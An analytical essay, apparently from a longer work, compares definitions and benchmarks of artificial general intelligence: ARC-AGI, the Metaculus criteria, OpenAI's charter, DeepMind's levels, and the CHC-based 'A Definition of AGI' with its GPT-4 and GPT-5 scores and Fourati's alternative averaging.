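There are two good reasons to replace a test like this once machines solve it. When every good system scores close to 100%, the scores can't be used to rank them. And once the puzzles are well known, developers can train on thousands of similar ones, which is the way of gaining skill that Chollet objected to. A high score may then come from practice, and the score doesn't show how much practice contributed. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency. However,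 that comparison is based on the cost of running the systems, while Chollet's definition is mainly about how much experience they needed. Developers rarely publish enough about their training to work that out.

When Chollet announced the o3 result, he also gave a criterion for ending the series of tests. He wrote that we will know AGI has arrived when it is impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Each new test in the series is chosen on this same principle.

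Hendrycks and his co-authors take nearly the opposite approach in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They complain that the term has acted as "a constantly moving goalpost", and they offer a fixed list of abilities on which a score of 100% means AGI. Chollet's criterion is much less likely than a fixed list to leave out an ability, because anyone who notices a gap can turn it into the next test.

But his criterion can only show that AGI hasn't arrived. One task that is easy for people and hard for machines is enough for that, while a failure to find one may mean only that nobody has looked hard enough. According to the AGI Society, the organizers likewise warn that even a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not prove AGI. The criterion would be almost useless to a government that wanted to write AGI into a law, since no particular result could show that it had been met. It also counts only the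 tasks on which people are ahead. By the time no such task remained, the machine would probably be far better than people at many others, so the criterion sets a late and demanding threshold for AGI.

### Four tests on a forecasting site

The forecasting site Metaculus needed a criterion that could deliver a "yes", because people were going to predict the date. In 2020 it opened a question about the first "weakly general AI". A single system would have to do four things:

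1. pass a text-only Turing test hard enough to win the silver award of the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots
2. score at least 90% on a toughened version of the Winograd schemas, the pronoun puzzles about trophies and suitcases
3. score as well as a student at the 75th percentile on the math section of the SAT, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
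4. learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen alone and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play

The question also required a unified system, to rule out four separate programs joined together. The system should be able, for example, to explain its SAT answers or say what is happening in the game.

Some of this seemingly precise wording soon became hard to apply. The Loebner contest has ended, so someone has to judge which other test is hard enough to replace it. It is also very difficult to confirm that a model trained on much of the internet has seen fewer than ten SAT exams. Taken literally, that limit could disqualify a system that had seen more, even if it could do the math well without them. Fixing the criteria in advance prevents people from changing them later, but few people would accept a system that met these criteria as AGI, since most researchers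 had already stopped treating two of the four tests as signs of general intelligence.

### Paid work as the measure

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI by comparing machines with people at economically valuable work, which avoids the science of intelligence. Most people who worry or get excited about AGI care about its effects on jobs and the economy, so a definition based on work stays relevant to them. OpenAI also tied a promise to the definition. If another project that took safety seriously came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it.

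In *Do we already have AGI?*, published in early 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd took the definition to mean that you would rather hire an AI than a human for almost any job. He judged that this was clearly not yet the case. Aguilera Briones is more cautious and thinks such a definition can't settle a claim of AGI without evidence that machines are replacing workers. A system could be good enough for years before that evidence appeared, because employers are slow to reorganize and some jobs require a human by law.

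Like Nilsson's employment test, the standard shifts as machines improve, because tasks that machines make very cheap can become a smaller share of economically valuable work.

The charter also uses the plural "systems", so a thousand narrow programs, each better than people at one occupation, might together meet the definition even if none of them is general. That may be fine if the question is about jobs, but it is an odd result for a definition of artificial general intelligence.

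### DeepMind's levels

By 2023 Legg had co-founded DeepMind, which now belonged to Google. With Meredith Ringel Morris and other colleagues there he published "Levels of AGI", which replaced the single line between AGI and everything else with a grid. One side of the grid gives the level of performance and the other says whether a system is narrow or general. Apart from a level 0 for software that isn't AI, such as a calculator, the grid looks like this:

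| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | None |
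| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all people | AlphaFold | None |

The grid makes some old arguments unnecessary, such as whether Deep Blue was "really" intelligent. On the grid, Deep Blue is a virtuoso at chess with no generality. A general system has to handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including some that involve thinking about one's own thinking, such as planning. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), one of the framework's principles is that it doesn't matter how a system does these tasks. Morris and her colleagues differ from Chollet on this point, because they put two systems with the same results on the same level even if one needed a million times more training.

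Morris and her colleagues thought that "Competent AGI" came closest to what most people had meant by AGI. The label has caught on to some extent, but not always with the same meaning. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses it for a system with "roughly median human-level intelligence". The grid requires more, because it compares a system with the median *skilled* adult, meaning somebody who can do the task. The median adult can't translate Japanese or prepare a company's accounts. If the skilled group changes with the task, a Competent AGI would match an average translator at translation, an average accountant at accounting, and so on through most tasks, which no human being can do. Todd thinks that skilled people are the right comparison because employers don't hire people at random. That seems right for questions about work, but it is a much higher standard than "competent" suggests.

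Performance has five levels above zero, but generality has only two categories, narrow and general. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticize this in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) and propose several degrees of generality instead. An agent reaches one of these degrees when it can work across most human cognitive domains. Their scale better describes systems that can do many things but far from everything, including most language models. But someone has to decide where one domain ends and the next begins.

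Todd reports that the 2025 update of the paper still put the best systems at "Emerging". Morris and her colleagues made that judgment without a set of tasks to run. Burnell and colleagues, who work at the same company, call the levels a "first step" and complain that efforts to measure progress toward AGI still lack solid comparisons with human performance.

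## The ten abilities of the October 2025 definition

Google DeepMind's levels specified how good a general system had to be, but not what it had to be good at. In October 2025, a group of 33 authors led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety published a list of abilities. The group included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who has spent decades writing and studying intelligence tests. The list comes from McGrew's field.

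*A Definition of AGI* defines AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". Versatility means breadth and proficiency means depth, so a system that excels at math but can't remember what happened the day before doesn't qualify. To keep the criteria from shifting as machines improve, the paper names ten broad abilities, divides each into narrower ones, and gives sample tasks for all of them. A system has to do everything on the list to score 100% and count as AGI.

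"Well-educated" is a demanding standard. Hendrycks and his co-authors explain that a score of 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything they test, not just anyone with a college degree. The math alone ranges from simple arithmetic to multivariable calculus. Plenty of good doctors and lawyers would score below 100%. But the system is compared with one well-educated person, so it doesn't have to match the best translator, the best surgeon and the best accountant all at once.

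The definition also leaves out physical skills, such as handling tools and feeling textures, because it is meant to measure an AI's mind and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". A machine could therefore qualify as AGI without being able to attempt Wozniak's coffee test.

The definition doesn't count economic value. OpenAI and Microsoft had reportedly considered treating an AI as AGI once it could generate $100 billion in profit, but Hendrycks and his co-authors point out that the iPhone has made billions without being generally intelligent. They use the term "Replacement AI" for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. It is one of seven types of AI they define, some of which could arrive before AGI. Another is an AI that can engineer a pandemic virus, so a low AGI score doesn't show that a system is safe.

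### How psychologists find abilities in test scores

The ten abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. They derived their lists of abilities from correlations between people's scores on different tests.

Psychologists measure this with a correlation, a number that is 0 when two sets of scores have no linear relationship and 1 when one rises exactly in step with the other. Suppose they give six tests to a thousand adults, three of them about knowledge and three about shapes and spaces, and get these (invented) correlations:

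| | Vocabulary | History | Science | Rotating shapes | Folding paper | Mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | | | | | |
| History | 0.72 | 1 | | | | |
| Science | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1 | | | |
| Rotating shapes | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 1 | | |
| Folding paper | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 1 | |
| Mazes | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 1 |

All the correlations are positive, so people who do well on one test tend to do well on the rest. But the tests also form two groups. The knowledge tests correlate with each other at 0.56 or more and the spatial tests at 0.48 or more, while no knowledge test correlates with a spatial test above 0.36.

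Factor analysis explains a table like this by a few variables that nobody measured directly, called factors. Two are enough here, and we can name them knowledge and spatial ability. Each test has a loading, which in this example is its correlation with its own factor:

- vocabulary 0.9, history 0.8, science 0.7
- rotating shapes 0.8, folding paper 0.8, mazes 0.6

The correlation between two tests in the same group is the product of their loadings. For vocabulary and history, that is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. For tests in different groups, it is the product of their loadings and the correlation between the two factors, which is 0.5 here. For vocabulary and rotating shapes, that is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36. Six loadings and one correlation reproduce all 15 numbers in the table.

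A single factor couldn't produce the correlations in the table. With one factor, each correlation would be the product of two loadings, one for each test. The correlation between vocabulary and history times the correlation between rotating and folding would then equal the correlation between vocabulary and rotating times the correlation between history and folding. In the table, the first product is 0.46 and the second is 0.12.

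The two factors correlate at 0.5. We can explain that correlation by a higher-level factor, the general factor *g*, or we can stop at two factors and just report it. Both descriptions fit the table equally well. Carroll and Horn disagreed about this choice. Carroll thought *g* was probably real, while Horn thought it was a statistical abstraction that corresponded to nothing in the brain.

For a book published in 1993, Carroll used the same kind of analysis on more than 460 sets of data and sorted human abilities into three levels. At the top is *g*. According to *Giftedness*, he put eight broad abilities below it, such as reasoning and visual perception, and more than 70 narrow ones at the bottom. As McGrew (2023) recounts in *Carroll’s Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, Horn compared the result to Mendeleev's periodic table, even though he and Carroll never agreed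 about *g*.

Unlike chemists counting elements, researchers using factor analysis have to use judgment to decide how many factors there are, so the comparison is slightly too generous. In May 2003, McGrew and Carroll analyzed the scores of 1,618 teenagers on 46 tests and found nine broad factors and *g*. When McGrew finished the second half of the analysis in 2022, he got ten broad factors, because speed had split into two. He merged the two kinds of speed again in other models of the same data, where separating them made no sense. Researchers with other purposes choose very different numbers. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) reduced the ten domains of the AGI definition to two, reasoning about new situations and knowledge gained from experience, to model how people's minds might change as they use AI.

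The factors that factor analysis can find also depend on which tests people took. If the adults in the example had taken no spatial tests, the analysis would not have found a spatial factor. The data behind Carroll's book date from 1925 to 1987, and *Towards a Model of Valued Human Cognitive Abilities* lists the countries they came from. Most are in Europe or the English-speaking world. South Africa is the only African country listed, and neither India nor China appears.

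CHC theory describes how people differ, so it could also omit an ability that every adult shares, even one nobody could get through a day without. If every adult can do something equally well, their scores don't vary and there are no correlations to analyze. This hardly matters to a psychologist comparing two children, but a machine could easily lack such an ability. The AGI definition tests some of these abilities with common-sense questions that almost any adult could answer, such as whether it takes longer to make a sandwich or bake a loaf of bread.

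### From CHC theory to the ten domains

Hendrycks and his co-authors used the lower two levels of the theory and did not include *g* as an ability to test. They wanted to test narrow abilities one by one because a system may pass a more general task by using a strength to make up for a weakness. The website for *A Definition of AGI* sorts the ten domains under four headings: acquired knowledge, perception, "central executive" and output. The table lists each domain with one sample task and the corresponding broad abilities, using psychologists' abbreviations.

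| Domain | Sample task | Source in CHC theory |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Describe what the Guardian Council does in Iran | Comprehension-knowledge (Gc) and domain-specific knowledge (Gkn) |
| Reading and writing | Find out from a product manual how long the battery's warranty lasts | Reading and writing (Grw) |
| Mathematical ability | Calculate the chance that more passengers turn up than a plane has seats | Quantitative knowledge (Gq) |
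| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule for sorting cards from feedback alone, and notice when it changes | Fluid reasoning (Gf) |
| Working memory | Put a short list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | Working memory capacity (Gwm) |
| Long-term memory storage | Answer questions about a short story after 48 hours' worth of other experiences | Long-term storage (Gl) |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses for a pencil as possible in a minute | Retrieval fluency (Gr) |
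| Visual processing | Say which flat pattern won't fold up into a given cube | Visual processing (Gv) |
| Auditory processing | Decide whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | Auditory processing (Ga) |
| Speed | Name the color of an image as quickly as possible | Processing speed (Gs) and reaction speed (Gt) |

Most of the domains correspond to a single broad ability. The two long-term memory domains were one ability in CHC theory until Joel Schneider and McGrew split it in a 2018 revision. Someone with severe amnesia shows the difference, since they may know dozens of uses for a pencil but can't retell a story from two days ago. To test storage, Hendrycks and his co-authors require a new session and no internet search, so the system can't look back at the story.

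By contrast, the speed domain merges two abilities that CHC theorists keep apart. One is how fast people get through easy, repetitive work, such as looking for a letter on a page, and the other is how many milliseconds they take to react. Merging them matters for machines because a system can write a page faster than any person and still be slow to respond to a picture.

The definition leaves out several broad abilities found in fuller versions of the theory, including smell, touch, physical coordination and the sense of one's own movement. This follows from the decision not to test physical skill, although one speed test requires the system to draw as many circles as it can with a computer mouse in 20 seconds.

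Emotional intelligence has no domain of its own either, though Schneider and McGrew proposed adding it to the theory in 2018. Hendrycks and his co-authors place social abilities in other domains. They count recognizing emotions in faces as part of vision, and knowing what makes people angry as common sense. Under reasoning, they ask whether a shopper who picks up a closed can of chips is likely to know that the chips inside are moldy.

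*A Definition of AGI* also includes abilities that intelligence tests for people rarely measure. Part of the retrieval domain checks whether a system makes things up. For example, an evaluator asks how Napoleon won his South African campaign, and the right answer is that he never fought one. This is the only part of that domain for which the paper names no matching CHC ability. The visual domain includes generating pictures, such as a horse with eight legs, and short videos. Hendrycks and his co-authors acknowledge that people usually need tools to produce a complicated picture, but they include the task as a rough measure of imagination.

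These changes are sensible, and some of them improve a list meant for machines. But the century of research on human test scores supports only part of the resulting list. The rest reflects what 33 people in 2025 thought an AI should be able to do. The sample questions are also in English, and many assume American culture. In one, the test-taker hears the opening of "White Christmas" and has to give the next word.

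### Why test makers adopted the theory, and who disputes it

*A Definition of AGI* calls CHC theory the "most empirically validated model" of human intelligence and notes that almost all the major individual intelligence tests now follow it, explicitly or implicitly. That is a good reason to take the theory seriously, though test makers also had practical reasons for adopting it.

Before the 1990s, psychologists often interpreted intelligence tests by fitting a theory to them after the fact. Publishers wanted a list of abilities they could defend, and Carroll's book gave them one backed by a huge amount of evidence. A 1986 meeting in Dallas between Carroll, Horn and the test author Richard Woodcock had already led to a new edition of the Woodcock-Johnson tests, the first individual test battery to follow the theory of Cattell and Horn. In 1999 the publisher Riverside was preparing another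 edition of those tests and a new Stanford-Binet, with some of the same people working on both. Woodcock persuaded Horn and Carroll to accept a common name for their theories so that everyone could discuss both tests in the same terms.

McGrew describes the combined name "Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory" as "an arranged marriage of convenience". The three psychologists never published a joint theory. Horn complained about the label within months, and Carroll was annoyed that readers thought he had settled his differences with the other two. McGrew therefore recommended in 2023 that people speak of CHC "theories". The October 2025 definition, which he co-authored, uses the singular "theory".

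Some critics have accused the theory's supporters of arguing in a circle. McGrew and his co-authors designed the Woodcock-Johnson tests to measure the CHC abilities, gave them to thousands of people, and then used the scores as evidence for CHC theory. McGrew accepts that the complaint had some merit in the early years but now considers it moot. He cites an analysis of 66 tests from six different batteries, with data from more than 3,900 people, which supported the CHC classification of all but one test.

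This is a decent reply, but only a partial one if most modern test batteries follow the same theory. The result isn't trivial, since tests written to measure the same ability can fail to correlate. Carroll's data are stronger evidence because they predate the combined theory.

Other psychologists doubt that the tests measure as many separate abilities as their publishers say. McGill and Dombrowski (2019) observe that publishers have offered more and more scores to fit the theory, while independent researchers have increasingly questioned whether many of the tests match it. Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom made a broader challenge the same year, arguing that *g* accounts for most of what these tests reliably measure. On this view, once you know a child's overall score, the separate scores for memory or visual processing add too little to base decisions on. Hendrycks and his co-authors refer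 readers to Canivez and Youngstrom's article but do not answer it.

Defenders can point to the analysis of 66 tests, and McGrew quotes one of the critics conceding that a CHC structure has fit "various datasets well". Both sides could be right, because researchers can show that an ability is statistically distinct even when a psychologist would learn little about one child from measuring it separately. In the invented table above, for example, two factors fit perfectly, but each test also shares a lot with the tests in the other group.

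This dispute does limited damage to the AGI definition. If abilities are correlated across people, half the tests are enough to give a good idea of how a person would do on the rest. This works for machines only if their abilities are correlated in the same way, so a long checklist might be more useful for machines than for people. The critics do weaken the claim that science has identified these ten abilities as the natural parts of intelligence. If the boundaries between them are partly a matter of judgment, a list of eight or twelve could be just as defensible and would produce different scores.

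### A fixed list from a theory that changes

CHC theory has been revised often. Carroll listed eight broad abilities in 1993, and *Giftedness* reports that a later version has 16. In 2012, in a passage that the test publisher HMH has quoted approvingly, Schneider and McGrew wrote that the theory's three founders would not let it suffer from "hardening of the CHC categories". They evidently regard revision as healthy.

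People adopted the definition to keep the criteria for AGI fixed, but it therefore rests on a theory that its own supporters want to keep revising. Hendrycks and his co-authors could keep the October 2025 list whatever psychologists discover, but it would gradually lose its claim to represent the best science of human abilities. If they instead updated the list along with the theory, the criteria for AGI would change again, though not for the reason people usually object to, which is that a machine has met them.

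An update that splits or merges domains can change a system's score, but it doesn't change which tasks the system has to do for 100%. For example, a system that does everything on the list perfectly except store new memories scores 90% with ten equal domains. If psychologists had never separated storage from retrieval, there would be nine domains, and the system would fail half of one and score about 94%. It falls short of AGI either way. Adding an ability is more serious. If emotional intelligence became an eleventh domain with new tasks, a system that had qualified as AGI might no longer qualify, even though the system itself hadn't changed.

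A government or company using the definition could avoid this by naming the version it means, just as building regulations can refer to a dated edition of a technical standard. The list would then stay the same for that law or contract, even if psychologists later adopted a different one.

The definition deliberately leaves the choice of tests open. Hendrycks and his co-authors say that it isn't a dataset, that their sample questions don't cover everything, and that evaluators should use the best tests available at the time. They reasonably expect this to make the definition last longer than an ordinary benchmark, since developers can't train a model on questions that nobody has written yet. But someone has to decide which tests are good enough and whether the system has passed. Hendrycks and his co-authors accept that different people may come up with different scores, and they leave readers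 to judge whether a grader was reasonable.

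## How the AGI score is computed, and what GPT-4 and GPT-5 received

*A Definition of AGI* grades an AI system out of 100 points, with ten points for each domain. The AGI score is the total as a percentage, so a system with 57 points scores 57%. Each domain's ten points are divided among narrower abilities. In mathematics, for example, arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus are worth two points each.

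Hendrycks and his co-authors gave every domain ten points because they didn't want to guess which abilities matter most. In people, the ability to reason about new problems predicts success on many other mental tests, which could be a reason to give it more weight, but they point out that this correlation may not hold in machines.

### From pass marks to points

A system earns points by reaching pass marks, and the rules differ between abilities. In algebra, it gets one point for solving problems at the level of the SAT, the American college entrance test, and another for solving problems from school math competitions. In science, it gets both available points for top grades in any two of the physics, chemistry and biology Advanced Placement exams, which American high-school students take for college credit.

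Perception, part of the visual domain, is worth four points. A system gets two of them for mastering one of five tasks, such as captioning a photograph, and the other two only if it masters all five, so mastering four tasks earns no more than mastering one.

These are some of the other pass marks:

| Ability | Points | What the system has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 2 | Get more than 85% on questions about everyday physical tasks and more than 80% on questions about everyday morality |
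| Deduction | 2 | Get 86% on a set of logic questions, which is the human level |
| Speech recognition | 4 | Transcribe clear recordings with a word error rate below 5.83% (2 points) and harder ones with a rate below 12.69% (2 more) |
| Avoiding made-up facts | 4 | Keep its hallucination rate below 5% on a set of short factual questions |
| Reading speed | 1 | Read at least as fast as the average well-educated adult |

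The "well-educated adult" in the definition stands for several different standards. On the speed tests, the standard is the average well-educated adult. The top grade on an Advanced Placement exam often corresponds to the 80th percentile or better among the students who take it. Full marks on one kind of reasoning puzzle require the 90th percentile of a human population.

Many of the pass marks refer to datasets, which are published collections of questions with known answers. Hendrycks and his co-authors say they usually treat a good result on a dataset as necessary but not sufficient for passing a task, so a system that does well may still need further testing. In the appendices, however, they accept a high enough score as sufficient for some tasks, including arithmetic, algebra and deduction, as long as the system also passes checks for memorization and robustness.

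AI companies sometimes train a model on the test questions or on very similar ones. A grader can guard against this by rephrasing questions or writing new ones of the same kind. In one sample problem, Janet has 22 green pens and 10 yellow pens, then buys 6 bags of 9 blue pens and 2 bags of 6 red pens, for a total of 98. If the grader changes 22 to 31, the answer becomes 107, and a model that has only memorized the published solution will get it wrong.

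Rephrasing a question doesn't always make it a fair test. One sample question for long videos is who took credit for levitating Nessarose in the film *Wicked*. A model trained on a plot summary could answer "Madame Morrible" without watching the film, however the grader words the question. A fair test would need a film that nobody has written about.

### A memory test and a reasoning test

One of the ten points for long-term memory storage depends on remembering a set of words. The test works like this:

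1. The grader shows the system between 10 and 20 words.
2. The system goes through 48 hours' worth of other experiences.
3. In a new session, with external tools switched off, the grader asks for the words in any order.
4. The grader calculates what share of the original words the system named (recall) and what share of its answers were on the list (precision). Both should be at least 90%.

Suppose there are 20 words to recall, and the system names 20 words but gets only 18 right. Its recall and precision are both 90%, so it passes. If it names 22 words and still gets only 18 right, its recall stays at 90% but its precision drops to 82%, so it fails. The precision requirement stops a system from passing by guessing many extra words.

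Step 2 is the hardest to carry out fairly. Over two days, a person has conversations, eats meals and sleeps, but a chatbot that nobody uses has no experiences. The grader has to decide how much text, sound or video amounts to 48 hours of experience. *A Definition of AGI* doesn't set an amount, so a generous grader could make the test much easier than a strict one would.

The reasoning domain gives four of its ten points for induction, the ability to discover a rule from examples. The test is Raven's Progressive Matrices, a series of puzzles in which the test-taker sees a grid of shapes with one missing and has to choose the piece that completes the pattern. Hendrycks and his co-authors have two private sets of these puzzles, and each set exists both as pictures and as descriptions in words. They average the system's percentile on the two sets and convert it into points:

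- below the 50th percentile of the human population: 0 points
- from the 50th up to the 90th: 1 point
- at the 90th or above: 2 points

They do this once for the pictures and once for the descriptions. A system at the 95th percentile on one set of pictures and the 81st on the other averages 88, so it gets one point for pictures. Because the puzzles are private, a model is unlikely to have trained on them, but outsiders who want to check the result have to use different puzzles.

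GPT-5 got two of the four points, probably both for solving puzzles from descriptions. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, report that top models did worse than most people when given the puzzles as pictures. When given descriptions, the models scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. Adam Khoja is one of the definition's 33 authors, and Laura Hiscott works for AI Frontiers, which published the article.

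### What the grader decides

The list of abilities, the number of points for each, and many of the pass marks are fixed, but the test items are not, and some of the grading depends on the graders' judgment. To award two points for natural speech, for example, graders have to decide whether a synthetic voice sounds "natural and not robotic".

Grading memory storage takes more judgment than grading most of the other domains. Only one of its nine tests, the word-set test, has a numerical pass mark. In another, the system reads a new 3,000-word story and later answers questions about it, and the grader judges whether it understood the plot, the characters' motives and the themes. GPT-4 and GPT-5 were easy to grade because neither remembered anything, so both scored zero. But two honest graders could give quite different scores to a future system that remembers about half of what it sees, and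 this domain might decide whether that system qualifies as AGI.

### The two profiles

Hendrycks and his co-authors graded two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025. They ran GPT-5 in "Auto" mode, which automatically adjusts how long the model reasons before answering. Each domain is worth up to ten points.

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Culture (1 of 2) |
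| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | Nowhere |
| Mathematical ability | 4 | 10 | Nowhere |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Induction (2 of 4), adapting to a changed rule (0 of 1) |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Sounds (0 of 2), images and video (1 of 4), combining senses (1 of 2) |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Everywhere |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Fluency (4 of 6), avoiding made-up facts (0 of 4) |
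| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Perception (2 of 4), generating images and video (2 of 3), visual reasoning (0 of 2), searching a scene (0 of 1) |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Voice (2 of 3), speech sounds, rhythm and music (0 of 1 each) |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Everything except reading, writing and arithmetic |
| **AGI score** | **27%** | **57%** | |

The first version of *A Definition of AGI* gave GPT-5 a total of 58%. Its summary listed five points for working memory, but the points for the separate parts added up to four. The paper's website now gives 57% and lists no scores for later models.

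GPT-5 gained 30 points over GPT-4. Twelve came from tasks that require pictures or sound (four in vision, six in hearing and two in working memory). Another 17 came from reasoning, mathematics, and reading and writing, and one came from general knowledge. It gained nothing in memory storage, memory retrieval or speed.

Pictures and sound count for more of the score than the vision and hearing domains alone. Those two domains are worth ten points each, but eight of the working memory points and two of the reasoning points also require pictures or sound. A system that could handle only text would therefore lose at least 30 points.

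### What the zeros mean

GPT-4 got zero in vision and hearing because, as tested, it couldn't take in or produce images or sound. It also got zero in reasoning, where it could attempt the logic questions and puzzles described in words but didn't reach any of the pass marks. A system can therefore score zero in reasoning and still solve some logic puzzles.

GPT-5 scored zero on some abilities despite substantial progress. It got neither of the two points for visual reasoning, which require a system to score above 80% on each of five datasets. One of these is SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning. Khoja and Hiscott report that on part of SPACE, GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, scored 43.8% and GPT-5 scored 70.8%, while people averaged 88.9%. GPT-5 had therefore closed more than half of the gap between GPT-4o and people on that part of the test.

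The four points for avoiding made-up facts also depend on a single pass mark. GPT-5 gave invented answers to more than 30% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and the limit is 5%. A model that cut its rate from 30% to 6% would be far more useful, but its AGI score wouldn't change. A model that refused to answer anything would meet the limit without showing that it could recall a single fact, though a sensible grader would notice this.

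The zero for adapting to a changed rule comes from the card-sorting test, where a system must make fewer than 15 total errors to get the point. Hendrycks and his co-authors relate this ability to the interactive puzzles of ARC-AGI-3.

Both models received three points for speed, but for different reasons. GPT-4 couldn't attempt many of the other tests, such as reacting to a flash of blue in a video. GPT-5 could process pictures and sound, but only slowly. It also often spent time thinking about simple tasks, and the grader counted that time.

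The zero in memory storage is the most serious. Developers freeze a model after training, so it doesn't learn from later conversations. It can still use text supplied within a session, so programmers give it an entire codebase to read at the start of each one. Hendrycks and his co-authors call such workarounds "capability contortions", because they use a strength in working memory to compensate for the inability to store anything. The workaround takes a lot of computation, and they argue that it fails for tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated experience.

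### Turning ten numbers into one

The AGI score is the unweighted average of ten domain scores, each out of 100. GPT-5's domain scores are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30, so its AGI score is 57%. If GPT-5 lost all of its mathematical ability but gained a perfect long-term memory, it would be a very different system with the same AGI score.

Hendrycks and his co-authors warn that the total "could be misleading" for this reason. They point out that a system that scored 90% but had no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia that severely limited what it could do. They recommend publishing the full profile along with the total, and describe their weights as one of many possible choices.

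Other weights lead to very different totals. Someone who cares mostly about academic skills might give half the total weight to knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. GPT-5 averages 96.7 on those three domains and 40 on the other seven, so its score would rise to 68%. Someone who wants an assistant that learns on the job might instead give 40% of the weight to memory storage and split the rest equally among the other nine domains. GPT-5 scores 0 on memory storage and averages 63.3 on the others, so its score would drop to 38%.

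Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to averaging the ability scores. He argues that mental abilities depend on each other, as reasoning depends on working memory, and that the weakest part of a complex system often limits the whole. Hendrycks and his co-authors likewise compare a mind to an engine held back by its worst component, but their average doesn't reflect this.

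Fourati replaces it with a family of averages called generalized means:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten domain scores, and p is an exponent that controls how much a high score in one domain can make up for a low score in another. With p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. Lower values of p penalize uneven profiles more heavily. For example, if there were only two domains, scores of 50 and 50 would give 50 for every value of p, while scores of 100 and 0 would give 50 with p = 1 but 25 with p = 0.5.

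GPT-5's result for p = 0.5 is the average of the square roots of its ten domain scores, squared. The roots add up to about 70, so their average is about 7 and the result is about 49.

The formula is undefined at p = 0, so it is replaced by the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. GPT-5 has a zero among its scores, so its geometric mean is zero. Its harmonic mean (p = −1) is also zero.

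Fourati nevertheless lists a geometric mean of 16 for GPT-5, because he replaces every zero with a tiny positive number to keep the calculation from failing. The result depends on this number, which has no empirical basis. If the number were ten times smaller, the geometric mean would be about 12.

He thinks any single value of p is either too lenient or too harsh, so he recommends averaging M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. This average is the area under the curve divided by the width of the range. On this measure GPT-4 gets 7% and GPT-5 gets 24%. He used the scores from the first version of the paper, but the correction to working memory makes very little difference.

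| Way of combining the ten domains | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average, equal weights | 27% | 57% |
| Half the weight on knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics | 36% | 68% |
| 40% of the weight on memory storage | 18% | 38% |
| Generalized mean, p = 0.5 | 15% | 49% |
| Geometric mean, p = 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Fourati's area measure | 7% | 24% |

Fourati is right that an average can make a badly unbalanced system look good. His alternative also has problems, mostly because it is so sensitive to zeros. If GPT-5's memory storage score rose from 0 to 1 out of 100, its geometric mean would jump from 0 to about 39. Raising storage from 1 to 30 would add only another 15 or so. Yet a user would hardly notice the first improvement, while the second could make the system much more useful.

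The area measure reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. A system with full marks in nine domains and zero in memory storage would score only about 36%, ignoring the tiny number that replaces the zero. The score also depends on the chosen range of exponents. Averaging from 0 to 1 instead of from −1 to 1 would give GPT-5 about 45% instead of 24%.

Fourati defends the lower GPT-5 score of 24% by comparing it with results on other tests. The most powerful version of GPT-5 scored about 18% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which is closer to 24% than to 58%, and GPT-4 scored about 6% on a set of hard reasoning questions. These comparisons are weak support, because a percentage on a puzzle test depends on how hard the designers made the puzzles, and there is no reason for it to match a percentage of AGI.

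He also calls 24% an upper bound, because the domain scores are averages too. If he uses geometric means within the domains as well, GPT-5 drops from 60 to almost zero on hearing, because it got no points for speech sounds, rhythm or music. But a tone-deaf person who failed the music test would also score almost zero on hearing, even if they could follow every conversation in a noisy bar. That rule is too strict for human hearing, and it's hard to see why it would work better for machines.

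The choice of tests can matter more than the formula. Fourati applied the area measure to 17 other benchmarks, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 67%, not far below its ordinary average of 72%. None of these benchmarks measures whether a model can store new memories for days, so the result doesn't include the zero that lowers GPT-5's score so much. Fourati acknowledges that such a score doesn't measure abilities the benchmarks leave out.

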